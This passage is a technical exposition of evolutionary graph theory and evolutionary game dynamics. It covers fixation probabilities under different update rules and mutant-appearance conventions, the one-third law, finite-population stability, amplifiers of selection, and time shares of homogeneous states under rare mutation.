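If a mutant is equally likely to appear at any of the nine positions, its neutral fixation probability is the average of the nine reproductive values, 1/9, or about 0.111. The table lists the quantities used in the calculation for both update rules.

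| Update rule | Position | Neutral fixation probability from there | Chance that a newborn mutant arises there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | Hub | 1/65 | 8/9 |
| Birth-death | Each leaf | 8/65 | 1/72 |
| Death-birth | Hub | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| Death-birth | Each leaf | 1/16 | 1/9 |

Under birth-death updating on a star, most mutants arise at the hub, which is the worst place to start. Their fixation probability falls further below 1/N as the star grows, where N is the population size. For a star with n leaves, Allen and Tarnita's formula gives a neutral mutant a fixation probability of 2n/(1 + n + n² + n³). With 100 leaves this is about 0.0002, roughly one-fiftieth of 1/N. Under death-birth updating, every position is equally likely to receive the next newborn, so a mutant placed uniformly at random and one that arises as a newborn have the same fixation probability, which is 1/9 for a star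 with 8 leaves.

Under uniform appearance the neutral value is always 1/N, because the reproductive values add up to 1. Under temperature-weighted appearance it is 1/N only in special cases, such as when all positions receive newborns equally often or all have the same reproductive value. On the eight-leaf star, a mutant with ρ_A = 0.05 would have less than half the neutral value under uniform appearance and nearly twice the neutral value under temperature-weighted appearance. The choice also affects whether a star counts as an amplifier of selection, which is a structure that exaggerates differences in fitness. According to *Strong Amplifiers of Natural Selection* (2018), a star is an amplifier under uniform appearance but not under temperature-weighted appearance.

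For birth-death updating on undirected, unweighted graphs, the temperature-weighted value can never exceed 1/N. Multiplying each vertex's temperature by its reproductive value and adding up gives

Nρ = [Σ_edges 2/(k_i k_j)] / [Σ_i 1/k_i]

For any two degrees, 2/(k_i k_j) is at most 1/k_i² + 1/k_j². If we replace each edge's term in the numerator with this upper bound, vertex i contributes 1/k_i² for each of its k_i edges, or 1/k_i in total. The numerator is therefore at most Σ_i 1/k_i, which is the denominator. The two are equal only if neighbours have equal degrees, which on a connected graph means that every vertex has the same degree.

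Other structures can raise the neutral fixation probability. For example, a population of ten might have two individuals upstream and eight downstream. In nine steps out of ten, an offspring of one upstream individual, chosen at random, replaces the other. In the remaining steps, an upstream offspring replaces a random downstream individual. Downstream offspring never survive, so the two upstream positions have reproductive value 1/2 each and the others have none. A mutant that arises at birth starts upstream 90 per cent of the time, so ρ is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, compared with 0.1 under uniform appearance.

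The neutral value determines how quickly harmless mutations accumulate. With temperature-weighted appearance, they become fixed at a rate of Nuρ per generation, instead of the rate u found earlier for a well-mixed population. The rate is 4.5u for the upstream pair and about a quarter of u for the eight-leaf star under birth-death updating. *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* takes its title from such effects.

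Whichever convention a modeller chooses, ρ_A and ρ_B are equal under neutral drift, because A and B then differ only in name and are equally likely to arise at any given position. We can therefore compare ρ_A with ρ_B without knowing the neutral value.

### When position makes no difference

A graph is isothermal if all its vertices have the same temperature, as they do in any undirected, unweighted graph whose vertices all have the same degree. On an isothermal graph, the total weight of the edges leaving any group of vertices equals the total weight of those entering it. If mutants of constant fitness r hold such a group under birth-death updating, their number rises with probability proportional to r times the outgoing weight and falls with probability proportional to the incoming weight. A fall is therefore 1/r times as likely as a rise in every mixed state, just as in a well-mixed population,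 so the formula (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N) from the previous section holds for every starting vertex.

Adlam and Nowak show that this result, the isothermal theorem, still holds approximately when a graph has small irregularities, which makes it more useful in practice. If outgoing and incoming weights differ by at most a small fraction ε for every group of vertices, the fixation probability of a randomly placed mutant differs from the well-mixed value by at most ε. They also prove that large random graphs with independently chosen edge weights are very likely to have fixation probabilities close to the well-mixed value. Their simulations of small-world and scale-free networks gave similar results, which suggests that the star is an extreme case.

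The theorem covers constant fitness and birth-death updating. In a game, a cooperator with cooperating neighbours may be much fitter than one surrounded by defectors, so the fixation probability generally depends on where the cooperators are as well as how many there are.

### Where the last resident survives

A fixation probability can be calculated for each position where a mutant might start, but it doesn't show where the takeover ends. Brewster and colleagues study this end point, which they call the fixation location: the position of the last resident just before the mutant type takes over. Their model uses birth-death updating, and mutants have a constant fitness at least as high as that of residents.

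On a star, the last resident is always at a leaf, because mutants can take a leaf only while they hold the hub, and residents can retake the hub only by sending offspring from a leaf. More generally, the last resident tends to survive at a vertex with a low temperature, where few offspring arrive to replace it. Brewster and colleagues found this pattern on nearly every small undirected graph with unequal temperatures. In simulations on a map of the Charles River basin, the last resident was almost always at a low-temperature headwater. The pattern can fail on graphs with directed edges. Under death-birth updating, temperature does not predict where the last resident will be, because every individual is equally likely to die.

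The fixation location is linked to the fixation probability by an exact equation. Suppose that the only resident left is at v, and that v has temperature θ_v. Mutant offspring arrive there at a rate proportional to rθ_v. The resident reproduces at a rate proportional to 1, and since all its neighbours are mutants, its offspring always replaces one. The next change therefore completes the takeover with probability rθ_v/(rθ_v + 1). For a mutant that started at u,

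P(takeover ends at v) = n_u(v) × rθ_v/(rθ_v + 1)

where n_u(v) is the expected number of changes that begin with v as the last resident position. Adding this up over all v gives the fixation probability from u.

On the eight-leaf star with r = 1, a lone resident at a leaf is replaced at the next change with probability 1/9. Otherwise, its offspring replaces the mutant at the hub. A mutant that starts at a leaf takes over with probability 8/65, so by the equation the expected number of changes from states with one resident left is 9 × 8/65, or about 1.1. Most mutants never reduce the residents to one, but those that do usually do so several times.

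A mutant's starting position can influence where its takeover ends even when it does not affect the chance of fixation. On a directed cycle, every vertex sends offspring only to the next one, so all vertices have the same temperature and a mutant has the same fixation probability wherever it starts. In a neutral takeover on a large cycle, the last resident is almost equally likely to be at any vertex. If the mutant is three times as fit as the residents, the takeover tends to end near the vertex opposite its starting point. As the mutant's relative fitness r grows without limit, the end point moves to the vertex just behind the start, which is the last one the mutants reach.

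Brewster and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to infer where a takeover began from where it ended, assuming that the mutant was equally likely to arise at any vertex. The answer can depend heavily on that assumption. If a neutral takeover of the eight-leaf star has just ended at some leaf, the probability that it began at the hub is 1/65 under uniform appearance. Under temperature-weighted appearance it is 1/2, because a mutant that starts at the hub is unlikely to take over, but eight times as many mutants arise there as at all the leaves together.

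## Favoured to replace and favoured over

Selection can favour A in two senses. A is favoured to replace B if ρ_A exceeds its neutral value, so that a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a neutral mutant would be. A is favoured over B if ρ_A exceeds ρ_B, so that a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a lone B is to take over a population of As.

Papers use different terms for these criteria. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) call a mutant "beneficial" if its fixation probability exceeds the neutral value, and use "favoured" only when comparing ρ_A with ρ_B. They treat the two criteria as complementary and warn that on some graphs the payoffs can change the neutral value.

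In a well-mixed population of size N, the neutral fixation probability is 1/N for both types. If ρ_A is above 1/N and ρ_B is below it, A is both favoured to replace B and favoured over B. This always happens when A has a constant fitness advantage. In a game, however, both probabilities can be above 1/N or both below it, and then either type may have the larger one. Taylor and colleagues say that selection "favours change" if both are above 1/N and "opposes change" if both are below.

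### Three payoff conditions

For weak selection in a large well-mixed population, simple inequalities between the payoffs decide all three questions:

- A is favoured to replace B if a_AA + 2a_AB > a_BA + 2a_BB
- B is favoured to replace A if a_BB + 2a_BA > a_AB + 2a_AA
- A is favoured over B if a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + a_BB

Nowak and colleagues found the condition for A to be favoured to replace B, which became known as the one-third law. Dividing both sides of the inequality by 3 gives the average payoffs of the two types when one third of the population are As, so A is favoured to replace B if As earn more than Bs at that point. Likewise, B is favoured to replace A if Bs earn more than As when one third of the population are Bs. A is favoured over B if As earn more than Bs when the population is evenly split.

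The game with payoffs (a_AA, a_AB, a_BA, a_BB) = (5, 0, 2, 2) is a version of the stag hunt. An A hunts a stag and can catch it only with another A, while a B catches a hare worth 2 whatever its partner does. In a second game, with payoffs (1, 3, 4, 1), each type does better against the other type than against its own.

| Share of As | Question | Payoffs in (5, 0, 2, 2) | Payoffs in (1, 3, 4, 1) |
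|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Is A favoured to replace B? | A 1.67, B 2: no | A 2.33, B 2: yes |
| 2/3 | Is B favoured to replace A? | A 3.33, B 2: no | A 1.67, B 3: yes |
| 1/2 | Is A favoured over B? | A 2.5, B 2: yes | A 2, B 2.5: no, B is favoured over A |

A strategy can be favoured over its rival without being favoured to replace it, and favoured to replace it without being favoured over it. In the stag hunt, A is favoured over B even though neither type is favoured to replace the other. In the other game, each type is favoured to replace the other, but only B is favoured over its rival.

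The differences are small when selection is weak. With N = 100 and δ = 0.001, a neutral mutant has a fixation probability of 0.01. In the stag hunt, ρ_A is about 0.00983 and ρ_B about 0.00938, so a lone stag hunter is slightly less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters is less likely still. In the other game, ρ_A is about 0.01016 and ρ_B about 0.01068.

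In both games the two types earn the same when 40 per cent of the population are As. In the stag hunt As earn less below that point and more above it, which makes it a coordination game, one in which each type does best when it is common. If the crossing point in a coordination game lies below one third, A is favoured to replace B, and if it lies above two thirds, B is favoured to replace A. Between these values, neither is favoured to replace the other, but A is favoured over B if the crossing point is below one half. Economists call A risk-dominant in that case, because A is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to choose either strategy.

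### Where the weights come from

The weights follow from the formula for ρ_A. Let Δ_j be the payoff difference F_A − F_B when there are j As. Under weak selection, the ratio γ_j of the chances of a fall and a rise is approximately 1 − δΔ_j. In the denominator of ρ_A, which is 1 + γ_1 + γ_1 γ_2 + …, the factor γ_1 appears in N − 1 terms, γ_2 in N − 2, and γ_j in N − j. To first order in δ, the denominator is therefore N − δ Σ (N − j)Δ_j, which gives

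ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (δ/N²) Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} (N − j) Δ_j

Exchanging the two types gives

ρ_B ≈ 1/N − (δ/N²) Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} j Δ_j

For ρ_A, the payoff difference counts most when As are rare. With weights N − j, the average share of As is about 1/3 in a large population. Because Δ_j changes linearly with j, its weighted average equals its value at that share. For ρ_B the weights are reversed and the average share is 2/3. Subtracting the two expressions gives

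ρ_A − ρ_B ≈ (δ/N) Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} Δ_j

Here the weights N − j and j add up to N in every state, so all mixed states count equally and the average share of As is 1/2.

*The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains the weights by counting how often a lone mutant's lineage passes through each state. Most lineages die out early, so states with few As occur more often. Under neutral drift, the population visits the state with j As an average of 2(N − j)/N times before one type takes over, counting only steps in which the number of As changes. For N = 100, this is 1.98 times for the state with one A and 0.02 for the state with 99. Averaged over an invasion attempt, an individual meets Bs twice as often as As, which is why the payoffs against B have a weight of 2.

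In a small population the conditions need a correction. For weak selection and any N, A is favoured to replace B if

(N − 2)a_AA + (2N − 1)a_AB > (N + 1)a_BA + (2N − 4)a_BB

and A is favoured over B if

(N − 2)a_AA + N a_AB > N a_BA + (N − 2)a_BB

By the second inequality, stag hunters are favoured over hare hunters only in populations of more than six. Antal and colleagues give an example with a higher threshold. With payoffs (10, 3, 11, 1), B is favoured over A up to N = 17, neither is favoured at N = 18, and A is favoured over B from N = 19. They attribute this dependence on N to the rule that individuals do not play against themselves. If they did, the condition for A to be favoured over B would be a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + a_BB for every N.

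### When the tests agree

The tests can disagree only if the payoff difference changes sign as A becomes more common. If A players earn more than B players in every mixed state, then every γ_j is below 1 and ρ_A > 1/N > ρ_B, however strong selection is.

One important class of games never has such a change of sign. Suppose that switching from B to A changes a player's payoff by the same amount against either opponent:

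a_AA − a_BA = a_AB − a_BB

The donation game has the property biologists call equal gains from switching, because a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses c whatever the partner does. Δ_j is therefore the same in every mixed state, so the tests give the same result however they weight the states. Under weak selection, ρ_A and ρ_B are also equally far from 1/N, on opposite sides. With b = 3, c = 1, N = 100 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0095 and a lone defector with probability 0.0105.

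Taylor and colleagues give an extreme case, with payoffs (3, 1, 3, 1) and fitness equal to payoff. Every individual earns 3 from meeting an A and 1 from meeting a B, so switching type gains nothing, and the types are neutral in an infinite population. In a finite population, a lone A has no other A to meet, so only its B rivals earn the 3. As a result, ρ_A is 1/(2N) and ρ_B is 3/(2N), and selection favours B both to replace A and over A at every population size.

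On a graph, Δ_j is no longer a full description, since payoffs depend on where the As are. Under weak selection, there is another reason for the tests to agree. Subtracting b − c from every payoff in the donation game gives a defector the payoffs of a "cooperator" with benefit −b and cost −c. If all individuals have the same number of neighbours, this subtraction has no effect on fixation probabilities to first order in δ. The first-order change in a fixation probability is also linear in b and c, so selection changes ρ_A and ρ_B by equal and opposite amounts on such a graph. Maciejewski and colleagues find that the tests also agree on stars, provided each mutant is compared with the appropriate neutral value.

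### Weak selection and large populations

The one-third law holds for a wide range of models. According to *Universality of weak selection*, Lessard and Ladret proved it for every process whose ancestry follows Kingman's coalescent, the standard model in which family lines, traced backwards, merge two at a time. However, *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size varies.

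Even with constant N, "weak selection in a large population" is ambiguous because the two limits can be taken in either order. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) compares the two orders. The one-third law holds if selection becomes weak first, so that Nδ is small, but not if the population becomes large first. In that second order, apart from borderline cases, A is favoured to replace B only if a_AB > a_BB and a_AA + a_AB > a_BA + a_BB. The condition for A to be favoured over B, however, is the same in both orders.

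In the game (1, 3, 4, 1) with δ = 0.001, A is favoured to replace B when N = 100 but not when N = 10,000, where ρ_A is about a fifth of the neutral value. A lone A still has an advantage, but As earn less than Bs once they are common enough, and in a population this large that disadvantage greatly reduces A's chance of fixation. B is favoured over A at both sizes.

A coordination game can change in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues consider payoffs (2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2), again with fitness equal to payoff. The crossing point is at 2/9, so by the one-third law, A should be favoured to replace B. It is for N from 10 to 76, but from 77 onwards neither type is favoured to replace the other. At N = 100, selection opposes both replacements, yet A is still favoured over B, with a fixation probability roughly 20,000 times as large.

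Strong selection can also affect the comparison of ρ_A with ρ_B. If fitness is 1 + δ × payoff, the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is a product of fitness ratios, which for large δ depend on more than payoff differences. Under the pairwise comparison rule, these ratios depend only on payoff differences, and Antal and colleagues show that the condition for A to be favoured over B then holds at every intensity of selection.

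### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory had an older test for whether a resident strategy can resist invasion. B is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if a_BB > a_AB, or if a_BB = a_AB and a_BA > a_AA. Selection then removes any sufficiently small share of As from an infinite population of Bs.

Nowak and colleagues argued that a finite population needs a stricter definition, because a mutant can be unfit while rare and still be favoured to replace the residents. They call B an ESS_N, an evolutionarily stable strategy for population size N, if it meets two conditions:

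- A lone A has lower fitness than the Bs, which means that a_AB(N − 1) < a_BA + a_BB(N − 2).
- ρ_A is below 1/N.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A is tit-for-tat and B is always-defect. In each round a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and then defects, so it earns 9 in total and its opponent earns 14. Two always-defect players earn 10 each.

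Always-defect is an ESS, since 10 > 9, and a lone tit-for-tat player is less fit than the defectors at every population size. But tit-for-tat is favoured to replace always-defect in a large population under weak selection, because 30 + 2 × 9 = 48 exceeds 14 + 2 × 10 = 34. The exact condition holds from N = 4 upward, so always-defect isn't an ESS_N at those sizes. This again requires Nδ to be small. But for any fixed δ, always-defect becomes an ESS_N once the population is large enough, and Nowak and colleagues found that populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation.

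A strategy can also be an ESS_N without being an ESS. In the earlier game with payoffs (3.1, 1.02, 3, 1), B is not an ESS, because 1.02 > 1, but it meets both conditions for an ESS_N in populations of up to 50.

Finite-population stability does not rank two strategies. Under weak selection, stag hunting and hare hunting are both ESS_N in the game (5, 0, 2, 2) for N ≥ 4, while neither strategy is ESS_N in the game (1, 3, 4, 1) for N ≥ 3. Being ESS_N means that a resident is protected against a particular mutant. Determining which of two protected residents selection favours over the other still requires comparing ρ_A with ρ_B.

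### Amplifiers and suppressors of selection

The comparisons so far are between types within one population. Evolutionary graph theory also compares population structures, usually for mutants with constant fitness. An amplifier of selection raises the fixation probability of fitter mutants and lowers that of less fit ones, relative to a well-mixed population of the same size. A suppressor of selection does the reverse.

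The table gives the results for ten individuals, with A ten per cent fitter than B and a mutant equally likely to arise at any position. The neutral value is 0.1 in every row.

| Structure | ρ_A | ρ_B | ρ_A/ρ_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.148 | 0.063 | 2.36 |
| Star, birth-death | 0.182 | 0.045 | 4.03 |
| Star, death-birth | 0.108 | 0.093 | 1.16 |
| Cycle, death-birth | 0.141 | 0.066 | 2.14 |

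The star is an amplifier under birth-death updating and a strong suppressor under death-birth updating. The cycle, a ring in which everyone has two neighbours, matches the well-mixed population under birth-death updating and is a mild suppressor under death-birth updating. In every row, though, ρ_A is above 0.1 and ρ_B is below it.

In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a model in which each step is a death-birth update with some fixed probability and a birth-death update otherwise. They prove that under uniform appearance the neutral fixation probability is 1/N on every connected undirected graph, whatever the mixture. When the two updates are equally likely, a neutral mutant has the same chance of taking over from every vertex. If neighbouring vertices i and j have k_i and k_j neighbours, the chance that i's offspring replaces j is (1/k_i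 + 1/k_j)/(2N), which is also the chance that j's offspring replaces i. Each vertex's offspring therefore replace its neighbours as often as its neighbours' offspring replace it, so every vertex has a reproductive value of 1/N.

We still need to show that a fitness advantage always raises ρ_A above its neutral value. We compare two copies of the population, each starting with a single A at the same position. A has fitness 1 in the neutral copy and fitness r > 1 in the other. We can match the chance events in the two copies so that every position with an A in the neutral copy also has one in the other.

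In a birth-death step, each A is at least as likely to be the parent in the copy with selection as in the neutral copy, and each B is at most as likely. So whenever the parent in the neutral copy is at a position that holds an A in the copy with selection, both copies can use the parent at that position and send its offspring to the same place. When that position holds a B in the copy with selection, that copy uses either the same parent or an A instead. Either way, the neutral copy cannot end up with an A that the copy with selection lacks. In a death-birth step, the same individual dies in both copies. An A is at least as likely to replace it in the copy with selection, because that copy has at least as many As nearby and selection gives them an advantage.

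So if A takes over the neutral copy, it also takes over the other copy. A's fixation probability from any starting position is therefore at least its neutral value there, and the average over positions is above 1/N on any connected graph with three or more vertices. Starting the copies with a single B instead shows that ρ_B is below 1/N. Brewster and colleagues state the result for fitter mutants under the two pure update rules, and the matching argument extends it to mixtures of those rules. The argument holds for each starting position, so A is still favoured by both tests if mutants arise more often in some places than in others, provided the pattern is the same for both types, although the neutral value changes.

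The graph can still make the advantage very large or almost remove it, but the update rule limits how much amplification is possible. Brewster and colleagues cite earlier work by Josef Tkadlec and others showing that amplification occurs only over a limited range of fitness advantages if any fixed share of steps, however small, is death-birth. In another study they describe, stars whose occupants can also replace themselves amplified selection when the share of death-birth steps was far below 1/√N and suppressed it when the share was far above. Structures that give fitter mutants a very high chance of fixation also tend to make fixation take longer.

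The matching argument depends on constant fitness. In a game, additional As can lower the fitness of the As already present or raise that of neighbouring Bs, so the copy with selection may lose an A that the neutral copy keeps. The graph can then change the size of the advantage and also which type has it.

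## Fixation probabilities and time spent in homogeneous states

The fixation probabilities ρ_A and ρ_B refer to different starting populations, but when mutation is rare, a single population alternates between the two. It stays all-B until an A mutant takes over, then all-A until a B mutant takes over, and so on. The two fixation probabilities determine how long these periods last, and therefore whether the population spends more time all-A or all-B.

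The argument has five steps:

1. Mutation is so rare that each mutant's lineage dies out or takes over before the next mutant arises.
2. The population is therefore almost always all-A or all-B, and it jumps between these two states.
3. In an all-B population, A mutants arise at rate m_A and each takes over with probability ρ_A, so jumps to all-A occur at rate m_A ρ_A. Jumps from all-A to all-B occur at rate m_B ρ_B.
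4. Jumps in the two directions alternate, so in the long run they are equally frequent. The time in all-B multiplied by m_A ρ_A must equal the time in all-A multiplied by m_B ρ_B, which gives

   (time in all-A) / (time in all-B) = m_A ρ_A / (m_B ρ_B)

5. If mutants of both types arise equally often, m_A and m_B cancel and the ratio of times is ρ_A/ρ_B.

In a Moran process with ten individuals, suppose A is ten per cent fitter than B and each newborn mutates with probability 1 in 100,000. Half of these mutations produce the resident type again, so a mutant of the other type appears about once in 200,000 steps. A neutral mutant's lineage lasts 28 steps on average before it dies out or takes over, and a ten per cent advantage changes this little, so two mutant lineages hardly ever overlap. With ρ_A = 0.148, about one A mutant in seven takes over, and an all-B period lasts 1.35 million steps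 on average. With ρ_B = 0.063, about one B mutant in sixteen takes over, and an all-A period lasts 3.2 million steps on average. The population is therefore all-A about 70 per cent of the time, since 3.2/(3.2 + 1.35) ≈ 0.70. If mutation were ten times rarer, both periods would be ten times as long, and this percentage would stay the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Allen and Tarnita use as an example, ρ_B/ρ_A was 5.24. The population therefore consists entirely of defectors about 84 per cent of the time and entirely of cooperators about 16 per cent. Cooperators still take over occasionally, and they remain until the descendants of a defector mutant replace them.

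### What is still assumed about mutation

Because the mutation rate cancels, a modeller can calculate ρ_A and ρ_B in a model without mutation and use them to predict what happens with mutation. Otherwise the modeller would have to choose a mutation rate u, calculate the stationary distribution, and repeat this for other values of u to see whether the answer changes.

Mutation still has to occur, though only rarely, and mutants of both types have to arise equally often. In a structured population, where they arise also matters.

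*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) uses a model in which the first step of the argument holds by construction. Mutants arise only in homogeneous populations, with probability u per step and at a random vertex. The balance equation is exact for every u above zero, including u = 1, because no new mutation occurs until the previous mutant's lineage has fixed or died out. The value of u affects only how much time the population spends in mixed states.

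Under this model, the previous section's ratios, for ten individuals and a ten per cent advantage for A, can be converted into shares of the time spent in homogeneous states. The population is all-A for 80 per cent of that time on a star with birth-death updating, 70 per cent in a well-mixed population, 68 per cent on a cycle with death-birth updating, and 54 per cent on a star with death-birth updating.

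The neutral fixation probability does not appear in the balance equation. In the stag hunt with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, selection favours neither type replacing the other, but ρ_A is slightly higher than ρ_B, so the population is all stag hunters 51 per cent of the time. In the coordination game with payoffs (2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2), selection also opposes both replacements at N = 100, but ρ_A is roughly 20,000 times ρ_B, so the population is all-A about 99.995 per cent of the time. Low fixation probabilities make takeovers less frequent but do not change the share of time spent in each state.

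### Why the shares are exact in the limit

For a well-mixed population, Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, derive the ratio of times directly. Let π_j be the long-run share of time with j As, and T_j⁺ and T_j⁻ the chances that this number rises or falls in the next step, now including mutation. The number of As changes by at most one per step, so it must rise from j to j + 1 as often as it falls from j + 1 to j:

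π_j T_j⁺ = π_{j+1} T_{j+1}⁻

Multiplying these equations for j = 0 to N − 1 gives

π_N/π_0 = (T_0⁺/T_N⁻) × ∏_{j=1}^{N−1} T_j⁺/T_j⁻

The first factor contains only the chances that a mutant appears in each homogeneous state, so it equals m_A/m_B. As u goes to zero, the product approaches ρ_A/ρ_B, its value without mutation.

In a population of two where A is twice as fit as B, there is only one mixed state and ρ_A/ρ_B is 2. With the mutation rule used above, the ratio of time in all-A to time in all-B approaches this value as u falls, and is exactly computable as 1.86 at u = 0.1 and 1.99 at u = 0.01. Mutation pulls the ratio towards 1 because a mutant newborn is equally likely to be either type, whatever its parent's fitness.

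On most graphs, and in games with more than two strategies, the states do not form a single line, so this calculation does not work. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) gives a more general proof for any process in which, without mutation, the population always ends in a homogeneous state and stays there.

The first step is to show that the share of time spent in mixed states vanishes as the mutation rate goes to zero. The limiting shares of time across all states form a stationary distribution of the process without mutation. This distribution gives mixed states zero probability, because without mutation the population eventually leaves every mixed state for good.

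Next they observe the process only when it is in a homogeneous state. Leaving out the mixed states can only raise the share of time spent in each homogeneous state, and the total rise goes to zero along with the share of time spent in mixed states. The shares for the homogeneous states therefore have the same limits in the restricted process as in the full one.

We still need the probability that the process, observed only when the population is homogeneous, switches from all-B to all-A. For this to happen, an A mutant must arise and its strategy must take over, possibly with further mutations along the way. Fudenberg and Imhof show that these further mutations do not matter in the limit. Any mixed population has at least a fixed positive chance of becoming homogeneous within a fixed number of steps, and the same two bounds hold for all sufficiently small mutation rates. The population is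 therefore extremely unlikely to stay mixed for very long, and the chance of another mutation during that time goes to zero. To first order, the probability of a switch is the mutation probability multiplied by ρ_A. All the switching probabilities shrink in proportion to the mutation rate, so dividing by that rate leaves the balance equation of the two-state chain.

The theorem assumes that, when mutation is rare, two or more simultaneous mutants are much less likely than one. It also assumes that the balance equations have only one solution, which holds if a single mutant of either type has some chance of taking over. Fudenberg and Imhof restrict mutation only in homogeneous populations. In mixed populations, mutation can depend on the state in any way, as long as its effect disappears in the limit. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another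 proof, which also covers processes that have a unique stationary distribution but cannot reach every state from every other.

In a structured population, a single mutation can lead to N different states, one for each position. To apply Fudenberg and Imhof's general theorem, we multiply the rate at which each state arises by the probability that the mutant takes over from there, then sum over the states. For A mutants this sum is m_A Σ_i μ_A(i) ρ_A(i), or m_A ρ_A. The shares of time spent in the homogeneous states therefore depend on fixation probabilities averaged over the mutant-appearance distribution, as in the definition of ρ_A.

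Allen and Tarnita state the result in terms of A's average frequency (Theorem 6). As the mutation rate u goes to zero, this frequency tends to a limit that is above one half if and only if ρ_A > ρ_B. The limit exists because each stationary probability in their model is a ratio of two polynomials in u. The probability of mixed states goes to zero, and A's frequency is 1 in all-A and 0 in all-B, so the limit of its average frequency is the share of time spent in all-A. Allen and Tarnita show that the ratio of this share to the share of time spent in all-B is ρ_A/ρ_B. They assume that the expected number of births per step is the same in every state, so both homogeneous populations produce mutants equally often.

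The last part of Allen and Tarnita's published proof has a gap. For any u above zero, the long-run probability of finding the population all-A is the same from every starting state, whereas a fixation probability depends on where the process starts. They replace one with the other when they let u go to zero, which amounts to exchanging two limits without justification. The theorem is still true, because Fudenberg and Imhof's method gives the same ratio without this exchange. Allen and McAvoy later extended the comparison to biased mutation and to sexual populations.

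### Counting mutations

Economists had been using rare mutations to choose between equilibria since the early 1990s, most famously in two 1993 papers, one by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and the other by Young. This approach is called stochastic stability. Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, describes stochastically stable states as those that keep a positive share of the stationary distribution in the limit.

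In the 1993 models, players who change strategy typically choose the best reply to what others are doing, so without mutation the dynamics are almost deterministic. A few mutants playing a worse strategy switch back. The population moves from one equilibrium to another only if enough players mutate at about the same time to make the new strategy the better one.

Suppose N = 100 players play the stag hunt with payoffs (5, 0, 2, 2), and in every period they all adopt whichever strategy earned more. Stag hunters (A) earn more than hare hunters (B) once there are at least 41 of them, so leaving all-B takes 41 mutations in the same period and leaving all-A takes 60. If each player mutates with a small probability u, the rates of these jumps are roughly proportional to u^41 and u^60. The ratio of time in all-A to time in all-B therefore grows like u^−19 as u falls, and the fraction of time spent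 in all-A approaches 1.

In the Moran process a single mutant can take over by luck, even against selection. The rates of jumps in both directions are therefore proportional to u, and both homogeneous states keep a positive share of the time. This is why the same stag hunt gives 51 per cent for all-A when δ = 0.001. For a similar reason, doubling the rate of B mutations would halve the ratio of time in all-A to time in all-B. When escape from the two states takes different numbers of mutations, a fixed change in the relative mutation rates makes no difference in the limit.

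Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem also covers a model of Glenn Ellison's in which an odd number of players sit in a ring and each chooses the best reply to its two neighbours. Suppose that A is risk-dominant, so that a player with one neighbour of each type prefers A. A lone B among As is then certain to disappear, while a lone A among Bs can spread. One mutation is therefore enough to leave all-B but not all-A, and the share of time spent in all-A goes to 1 as mutations become rare. The theorem allows at most one homogeneous state that no single mutant can overturn. If there were two, moving between them would take more than one mutation and the theorem would not apply.

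### Larger populations

With a constant ten per cent advantage, A's share of the time spent in homogeneous states rises from 70 per cent at N = 10 to 94 per cent at N = 30 and 99.99 per cent at N = 100. The ratio of the times spent in the two homogeneous states is a product with one factor for each mixed state, so it tends to grow or shrink exponentially with population size. Sandholm proves this for a broad class of imitation rules. Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy "selected" if its share tends to 1 as N grows, and show that in a two-strategy game one strategy is selected except in borderline cases.

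Which of two strategies predominates can depend on population size. Let fitness equal payoff, with a_AA = 1, a_AB = 3, a_BA = 2 and a_BB = 4. A player then gains 1 by choosing B, whatever the opponent does. But in a population of two, the only mixed state has one A earning 3 and one B earning 2, and the population is all A 60 per cent of the time. This share falls to 50 per cent for N = 3, 40 per cent for N = 4 and about 5 per cent for N = 10. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute such cases to "spite", meaning that an A gives up some payoff but reduces its rival's payoff by more. This helps A in a small population, where a single rival makes up much of the competition.

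In a coordination game, even a large population may spend most of its time at the equilibrium with the lower payoff. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with a_AA = 16, a_AB = 8, a_BA = 1 and a_BB = 24. An all-B population earns more than an all-A one, and B is also risk-dominant, since 1 + 24 is more than 16 + 8. Sufficiently weak selection would favour B in a large population. When fitness equals payoff, however, selection favours A. The population is all A about 94 per cent of the time when N = 10, and when N = 100 it spends more than nine million times as long in all-A as in all-B.

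Under strong selection, fitness ratios can favour A when fitness differences favour B. In a large population, a lone A among Bs has fitness 8 against the residents' 24, a ratio of one third, while a lone B among As has fitness 1 against 16, a ratio of one sixteenth. Fudenberg and colleagues compare the average logarithms of the two fitnesses as the share of As runs from 0 to 1. The average is 2.47 for A and 2.32 for B, so the ratio of time spent all-A to time spent all-B grows by a factor of about e^0.15, or 1.16, with each individual added to the population.

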